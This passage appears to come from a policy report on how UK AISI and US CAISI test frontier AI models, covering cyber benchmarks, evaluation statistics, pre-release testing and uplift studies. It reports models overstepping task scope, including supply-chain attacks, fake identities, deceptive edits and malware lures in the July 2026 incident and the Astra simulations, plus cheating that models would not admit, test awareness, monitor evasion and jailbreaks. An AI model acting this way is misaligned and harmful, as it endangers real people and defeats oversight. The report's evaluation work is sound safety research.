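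AISI published its own measurement of the lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It used 70 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest 8 usually need more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind.

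AISI also ran the models through "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from fewer tests, and because a stalled model might lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

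The range of four to seven months comes from this. The earlier range of six to ten months comes from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, and AISI has not published those tests in the same detail. The lag has probably narrowed, but AISI warns that the new figure does not show whether open models will soon match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

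The estimates depend on what the testers measured:

| Open model | Tester | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields, including cyber and maths | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four fields, including cyber and maths | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber only | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
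| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes used different short cyber tasks, and both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one institute's choice of tasks.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI (2026) released a joint assessment of the model on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

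The institutes tested Kimi K3 quickly, but the way it was hosted limited them to a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench results also vary slightly between reports. CAISI's assessment earlier in July put GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, not 24%. The difference is too small to change the ranking, but it is a reason not to read much into a gap of two or three points.

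Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety evaluations. The model used the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, so the company attributes all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

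### Is 62% better than 55%?

Two models' scores can still differ by chance when the testing conditions are identical. In another invented example, model A solves 62 of 100 tasks and model B solves 55. If the tasks are a random sample of some wider type of work, the standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 7 points. The 95% range for A's true lead runs from about −7 to +21 points, so B could be the better model.

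This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks. If both models took the same 100 tasks, the tester can look at each task in turn. Two quite different patterns would give the same totals:

| Result on a task | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve it | 54 | 40 |
| Only A solves it | 8 | 22 |
| Only B solves it | 1 | 15 |
| Neither solves it | 37 | 23 |

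Only tasks on which the two models get different results help show which is better. In pattern 1, the models differ on nine tasks, and A wins eight of them. If they were equally good, each of those nine tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split of 8 to 1 or wider would happen only about 4% of the time, so A is probably better. In pattern 2, they differ on 37 tasks, and A wins 22. Equally good models would produce a split at least that wide about a third of the time, so the same seven-point lead is weak evidence that A is better.

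This comparison requires both models' results on every task, which a tester who runs both models will have. A developer that has only its rival's published total cannot make the comparison.

The coin-toss calculation also relies on assumptions, mainly that each task is a separate piece of evidence. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern the same browser software, so a model that knows that software well could gain on many of them at once. NIST argues in AI 800-3 that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model, meaning a set of mathematical assumptions such as the formula linking ability and difficulty in CAISI's reports. Readers can then dispute the assumptions, which is difficult if a report gives only two percentages.

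Comparisons based on few attempts also need care. AISI and CAISI note that the two most reliable closed models completed "The Last Ones" in six and seven attempts out of ten. That difference is too small to justify ranking one above the other. The gap between seven successes in ten and Kimi K3's one in ten is much less likely to be due to luck.

### What limits these comparisons?

An institute may have to publish its comparisons without naming the models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference between models in the expert effort needed to get past their safeguards. This shows that strong protections are possible and that some companies lack them, but a hospital choosing between two products would need to know which one is better protected. A developer that hands over an unreleased model can reasonably ask not to appear in a public ranking, and an institute that relies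 on developers' goodwill may have to agree.

AISI does name models in some reports. For example, it compared GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anonymity is therefore mainly a problem for unreleased models and for results that could help attackers.

Uneven elicitation is harder to solve. Giving every model the same agent software and prompts is consistent, but the software may suit some models better than others. Tailoring the set-up to each model brings back the differences in effort that made developers' scores hard to compare. AISI did not tailor its set-up to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result, so the true lag would be shorter. It did check the effect of the budget, and with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of 96 tasks, each open model still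 matched the same closed models. Testers could also publish two scores for each model, one from a standard set-up and one from their best effort.

CAISI's political role raises a different concern. Its tasks, set out in a 2025 statement, include helping to ensure US dominance of international AI standards. All the assessments of particular models that NIST lists from September 2025 onward are of Chinese models. The first, on DeepSeek, measured censorship as well as ability and presented the spread of Chinese models as a national security matter, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki.

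There is little sign that this has distorted the scores. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, and AISI's tests support CAISI's cyber result for GLM-5.2. CAISI has also published findings that reflect well on a Chinese developer. It tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking GLM-5.2 with instructions hidden in emails, documents and calendar entries, and none worked.

The choice of what to compare is a more serious problem. CAISI's reports compare Chinese models with American ones, but contain very little about whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has the weakest safeguards. Since CAISI's publications were halted in 2026, it is also harder to know whether the institute has made such comparisons and kept them private. AISI has less reason to favour American companies, but it depends on them for access.

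### What can other testers do?

Once a model's weights are public, an institute has few advantages. At least four other organisations tested GLM-5.3 in the months after its release:

- Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, found that closed models had reached the same level on its cyber index six to seven months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
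- Irregular, a private security firm, found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) carried the story).
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
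- Anthropic found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, as Fasano and colleagues describe.

Anthropic's result may well be right, but the company sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3 and designed the test itself. Independent testers can also disagree. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but never refused when the task was simply to build an exploit. The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference.

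METR, an American nonprofit, has compared closed models from all the leading developers for longer than most. It estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. This puts rival models on a single, easy-to-understand scale. METR has also sometimes tested models before release by private arrangement. This kind of comparison does not require a government institute.

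Developers can also test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and both published results that August. OpenAI found, for example, that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. The exchange showed that competitors can give each other useful access. But it covered only two companies, each used tests it had designed, and each knew its own models far better than its rival's. Either company could also decide not to repeat it.

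Institutes have their clearest advantage with closed models, because they can ask several developers for versions without the outer safeguards. This access also helps them measure how far an open model such as GLM-5.3 lags behind closed ones, which requires accurate scores for both. If the public versions of the closed models block some of the hacking tasks, those models will look weaker than they are and the lag will look too short. An institute can supply accurate scores, and companies have less reason to suspect it of favouring a competitor because it sells no model of its own.

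## What does government testing before release add to a company's own tests?

A developer knows its own model best and can test it for longer than anyone else. An outside tester is useful if it finds something the developer missed, or publishes a finding that people would doubt if it came only from the developer. AISI's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good example of how this testing works.

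### The test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI voluntarily gave AISI the model before its public release. AISI ran it without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs that block hacking activity.

UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the limits of its task. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute knew what to look for because models from several companies had recently attacked real targets during tests. AISI gave Astra hacking exercises simulated entirely by Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. Petri uses language models to imitate the computer systems, so nothing Astra did could reach the real internet.

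Each exercise had a permitted target. AISI counted how often Astra instead attempted a supply-chain attack, which means secretly adding malicious code to software that other people will install. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a typical run, in which the model chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to submit the code for human review. Sometimes it posted supportive comments from other fake accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests.

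AISI also tested whether clearer instructions would prevent the attacks. In the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, it told the model more plainly that anything not listed was off limits. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This is useful to the developer and to anyone who deploys the model, because it shows that clearer instructions prevent most of the attacks but can't be the only protection.

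Testing also found that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, but the only reply it ever got was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as permission, even after noting that no human had written the message. This finding is useful to a company that relies on its agents to ask first.

The developer then makes repairs, mostly out of public view. OpenAI described this stage in some detail in September 2025, in an account of its work with both institutes. OpenAI had given AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, as well as models with some protections removed, and AISI had sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the defences against biological misuse. OpenAI changed the safeguards and AISI tested them again. The developer then summarises outside testing in the system card and decides how much to include. For Astra, AISI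 also published its own 32-page report, so readers do not have to rely on OpenAI's summary.

### Weak safeguards and bad behaviour

AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had examined. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Experts took minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and several hours in another released six months later. That is a large improvement and would deter a casual user, but a skilled attacker with a week to spare could still get through.

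Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI is better at the work, and notes that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff.

The comparison is only suggestive, because a system card is a poor record of what a government found. CAISI can test in classified settings, and its results may go to other agencies. Transformer also reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government forced the company to withdraw it, which may have been too late for the card. CAISI has also found serious flaws before. In the same 2025 account, OpenAI credited it with discovering two security holes in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's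 session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

Safeguard tests have a clear result, because the testers either get the harmful answer or don't. Tests of behaviour are harder because, as UK AISI put it, they have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, not just whether it could. AISI tested three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, although some models often refused to help with it.

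In July 2026, AISI reported that all five leading models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Within a week, AISI was dealing with a much more serious case.

### The July 2026 incident

The incident happened during a routine evaluation, not a pre-release test. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected organisations in June. AISI was comparing a new cyber range (a simulated network on which models practise hacking) with an older one. It did 122 runs across seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5. In each run, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from the network.

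According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the models worked inside virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems. AISI deliberately gave them access to the open internet, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Nobody told the models to avoid outside targets or not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to believe the task had no permitted solution.

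On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that Mythos 5 had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

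Mythos 5 had researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to make them or their AI coding tools run malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

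AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on someone being vigilant.

AISI stressed that the public cannot get these models in the form it tested. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for most models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies it to invited organisations without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart.

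### Did the model think the people were real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it mistook them for part of the test, better labelling might fix the problem. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation.

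Long tasks exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was live. They had the model continue the task from each edited summary, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

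With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

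A direct prohibition stopped most attacks, while facts about who would be hurt stopped none. In the Astra test, clearer limits also prevented most attacks but not all. Operators would normally put such a prohibition in the main instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably, but in the replay it appeared elsewhere.

Järviniemi and colleagues also studied how Mythos 5 justified continuing the attack. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file written for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the world was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect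 that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. AISI does not know how Anthropic trained the model. Much of the analysis also relies on the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes as it works), which may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

AISI tested whether Mythos 5 was unusual by running eight models through 100 simulated scenarios like the ones it had used for Astra. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

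| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

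The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it found no workable way to do it, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might attempt it. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, and its rate could have been higher if those runs had continued.

### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, the same day as AISI. In it, the company accepts that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

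Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training at Anthropic or from the newer models being better at recognising a test, and AISI says it cannot confidently tell which. An institute is useful here even without an answer, because a developer has an interest in crediting its training and few outsiders have the data to question that explanation.

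### What an institute can study, and what it owes

AISI could investigate the incident closely because it had run the test and held the complete records. It could also test models from two competing companies in the same scenarios, with their classifiers off and their full chain of thought visible. It is Anthropic's job to find out which part of the training caused the behaviour.

Companies also give close access to testers outside government. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, about incidents involving its models. Anthropic says its employees may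 share confidential information with the investigators.

The terms of outside reviewers' access vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Still, a government institute with its own funding and legal standing should find it easier to refuse a veto, if it is willing to risk losing access.

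Running dangerous tests also gives an institute duties to people who never agreed to take part, and the first is to contain the tests. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran, and general network security caught the problem three days late. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is building monitors that can block an action as it happens.

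Afterwards, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. It scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews, and published its first account a week after the alert. It is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which matters because AISI was otherwise investigating its own mistake. Incidents like this have raised questions about liability, according to The Record. If the maintainer had accepted the code, a government body would have been partly responsible for an attack on its own citizens or those of another country.

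### Is there enough time?

AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 took 87 days from the alert to the published findings. Developers are unlikely to delay a release that long for a voluntary test. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) places AISI's test of Astra in the same week as its release on 3 September. If that is right, OpenAI had at most a few days to act on the results, enough time to adjust a classifier or an instruction but not to retrain a model.

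An institute can avoid part of this problem by doing slower research after one release to improve the quick test before the next. AISI had scenarios based on the July incident ready for Astra about five weeks later, and can reuse them on the next model. But this means a pre-release test will mostly catch the kinds of failure that somebody has already seen.

### What if the model knows?

A model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave well only because it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 2% of runs. The newer Claude models, which attacked far less, raised that possibility much more often, so their low attack rates are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

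Recognising a simulation can also have the opposite effect, because a model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would in the real world. Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% could overstate how often it would really attack. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should still count such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also insisted that its targets were simulated when they were real people. Astra's attacks also broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not it thought the targets were real.

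Testers therefore have to choose between realism and safety. The July evaluation was realistic because it was connected to the real internet, which also made it dangerous. Simulations are safe, but the most capable models are increasingly able to recognize them. Developers face the same problem in their own tests, and an institute has no special solution to it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

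### Who decides what gets fixed?

The developer decides what to do about the problems a government test finds. The AI Security Institute's research agenda describes AISI as an "independent technical partner" to the companies, a role that doesn't let it order a fix or delay a launch. A developer can fix the problems that are easy to fix, accept the harder ones, and describe both in its system card as it sees fit. It can also skip the test, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September.

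Publication gives an institute some influence over these decisions, but AISI's report on Astra appeared 25 days after the model did. Until then, customers had to decide whether to use Astra without knowing how often it attacked outside targets. An institute could publish a short summary on the day of release, leaving out anything that would help an attacker, and later list the problems the developer had fixed. Developers might share less if they expected this, but if the findings stay private until after the launch, only the developer can act on them in time.

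## What does secret knowledge about threats make possible?

Some government tests depend on information that few people outside government have. A university can measure how well a model answers chemistry questions, but may not know which answers would help someone build a chemical weapon. Governments that have built such weapons, or spent decades trying to stop others from building them, know much more about this.

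### How secrets change a test

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a test for dangerous abilities should measure what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. Testers therefore have to specify the attacker, the harm they intend, and the bottleneck the model removes. They can then ask how much faster, larger, more reliable or better hidden the attack becomes, or how much less expertise it needs.

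Bottlenecks matter because an attack with several steps fails if any one of them fails. In an invented example, a plan has three steps, and each model helps with different ones:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Chance of completing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 50% | 4% | 1.8% |
| Model A | 100% | 60% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Model B | 90% | 50% | 12% | 5.4% |

Model A would probably score as more dangerous on a benchmark with equal numbers of questions on each step, because it helps with two of them. But Model B triples the chance of success, because it helps with step 3, where most attempts fail. A tester who knows where most attempts fail can write most of the questions about that step.

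Intelligence agencies also see what real adversaries attempt. An agency that has watched a hostile group break into networks knows which steps the group already does well with ordinary software and where it tends to give up. A model that automates the steps the group has mastered adds little to the group's abilities.

Someone also has to check the answers, and a fluent answer may contain an error that only a weapons specialist would notice. Checking is especially difficult for nuclear weapons, because US law prevents a company from simply hiring physicists to write an answer key. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone with no connection to the government.

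Secret knowledge gives governments less of an advantage in biology, where most of the relevant science appears in journals and many university virologists know from experience which experiments tend to go wrong. Anyone designing a test can also read Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past weapons programmes which found that poor management and a shortage of hands-on skill held several of them back.

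### Who holds the knowledge?

Most of the secrets belong to older and larger agencies than the institutes:

| Field | Main US holders | Main UK holders |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Department of Energy and its national laboratories | Atomic Weapons Establishment |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Departments of Defense and Homeland Security | Defence Science and Technology Laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | NSA; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | GCHQ, including its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |

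CAISI's mandate gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so it has to work with these agencies on anything secret. In November 2024 the centre set up a task force called TRAINS for this purpose, with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. The think tank IFP expects CAISI to develop its tests for weapons risks jointly with the energy or homeland security departments, which already employ the specialists. CAISI would contribute its agreements with developers and its skill at drawing out a model's full ability.

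Without someone in this role, an agency that has secret knowledge about threats can still lack access to the relevant AI model. IFP points out that CISA, which helps defend power grids and other critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release in 2026.

AISI works in a similar way. When the UK government renamed it in February 2025, ministers said it would build on the NCSC's expertise and work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. AISI and the NCSC have since written together about how methods for reporting software flaws could be applied to AI safeguards.

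*Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a job advertisement from the AI Security Institute (AISI) in early 2026, describes a new team that will draw on expertise "only available within government", especially from the national security community. The team writes detailed accounts of how AI agents could cause harm, then turns them into specifications for AISI's testers. Testers could use secret knowledge by following these specifications, without seeing the intelligence behind them.

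### A classifier built from a secret list

The best-documented case of a government turning nuclear secrets into a safeguard began in April 2024, when Anthropic started working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons. Together with the department's laboratories, they built a classifier, a program that separates conversations with people who may be seeking help with nuclear weapons from conversations with people asking about reactors, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the launch on 21 August 2025. As far as the public record shows, the work did not go through CAISI.

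The work had four stages:

1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment.
2. They wrote a list of warning signs, at a level of classification that let them share it with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, and used NNSA's examples to generate artificial test prompts. There were more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
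4. NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts, and Anthropic refined it and repeated the test.

The artificial prompts meant that NNSA did not have to reveal secrets and Anthropic did not have to reveal its users' conversations.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was correct on 96.2% of all prompts. Since all its errors were missed harmful prompts, these figures imply that roughly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were just over 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3 or 4% could still make no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts.

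Even a much lower false-alarm rate causes problems in practice. If 100,000 real conversations touch on nuclear topics and ten of them are dangerous, a rate of 1% would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic used it on real traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These results are encouraging, but nobody can calculate a detection rate for real traffic without knowing how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

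The method matters more than the exact accuracy. NNSA shared a list of warning signs and some example prompts, and Anthropic could build a working defence from them while other weapons information stayed classified. Anthropic also offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could do the same with NNSA. An institute could organise similar sharing for chemical weapons or cyberattacks, where the knowledge is spread across several agencies, and offer the list to every developer at once.

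### Measuring what AI adds

A classifier screens for dangerous requests, but it can't show whether the answers would have helped anyone. Researchers investigate that with uplift studies. These are usually randomised controlled trials, the method used to test new medicines, according to *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a report by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND.

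Researchers recruit people about as skilled as the attacker they have in mind, and randomly assign them to a group with the AI model or a control group with only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model. Specialists then mark the work, preferably without knowing who had the model. If 30% of the AI group succeed and 20% of the control group do, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

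Shen Zhou Hong, a co-author of the RAND report, led a trial that used this method in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 153 novices attempted a series of tasks modelled on virology work between June and August 2025. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of the 76 with only the internet. This difference is well within the range of chance.

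The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI helped. The true effect could have been anything from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and 6 points would nearly have doubled the control group's 6.6% success rate. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

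Studies of written work from the same period found much larger effects. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those without it.

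The most likely explanation is that novices struggled to carry out the instructions by hand, since models were already good at writing them in 2025. But the models in all three studies are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be much better at spotting what has gone wrong in an experiment, so these results can't show that today's models are safe.

Researchers running uplift studies need secret knowledge mainly to choose the task. A harmless substitute for a real step in making a weapon is useful only if it is hard in the same way, and a weapons specialist may be the only person who can confirm that. Institutes can also get models without their usual safeguards, which would otherwise lower the results of the group using AI.

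The control group is also becoming harder to define. Ordinary search engines now give AI-written answers, so a control group given "only the internet" has some help from AI unless researchers block it. A determined attacker could also download last year's best open-weight model, so it might be better to give the control group that model when testing what a new one adds. The measured uplift would then be smaller but more relevant to a decision about release. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run these studies and found that some solutions are emerging. These include standard libraries of tasks and fixed versions of the software, which would make studies easier to compare.

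CAISI is working on common methods too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft, SP 2400-801, for public comment from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) This is a sensible project for an institute because a method can be public even when the results are secret. A university statistician with no clearance could point out that a proposed study is too small, and the agencies that run classified studies could correct the mistake.

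### A chemistry test that Scale built with CAISI

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so testers also want a quick way to screen many models. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it contains 600 questions on subjects such as molecule design and synthesis procedures. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests, but DualChem uses realistic ones that could have a good or bad purpose.

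Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, their judgements of how serious a question was often differed from experts' judgements, and the models usually answered even when they had identified that the information could be misused. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

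These scores do not measure uplift directly, because no novice took part. A model that answers two thirds of the questions correctly might help a trained chemist, who could recognise the mistakes, but mislead a beginner. DualChem is most useful for deciding which models to put through a full trial and checking whether developers' safeguards respond to the right things.

The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had the staff to write the questions. Scale has kept the test data private so that developers can't train on it. That will help DualChem stay useful, but it may still become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative. Models' recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that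 researchers think are relevant to real risks. Threat specialists can help write more of these tasks.

### Who hears about the most sensitive discoveries?

NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. In December 2026, two developers had something unusually sensitive to report, and most of the agencies that responded publicly work in intelligence or cybersecurity.

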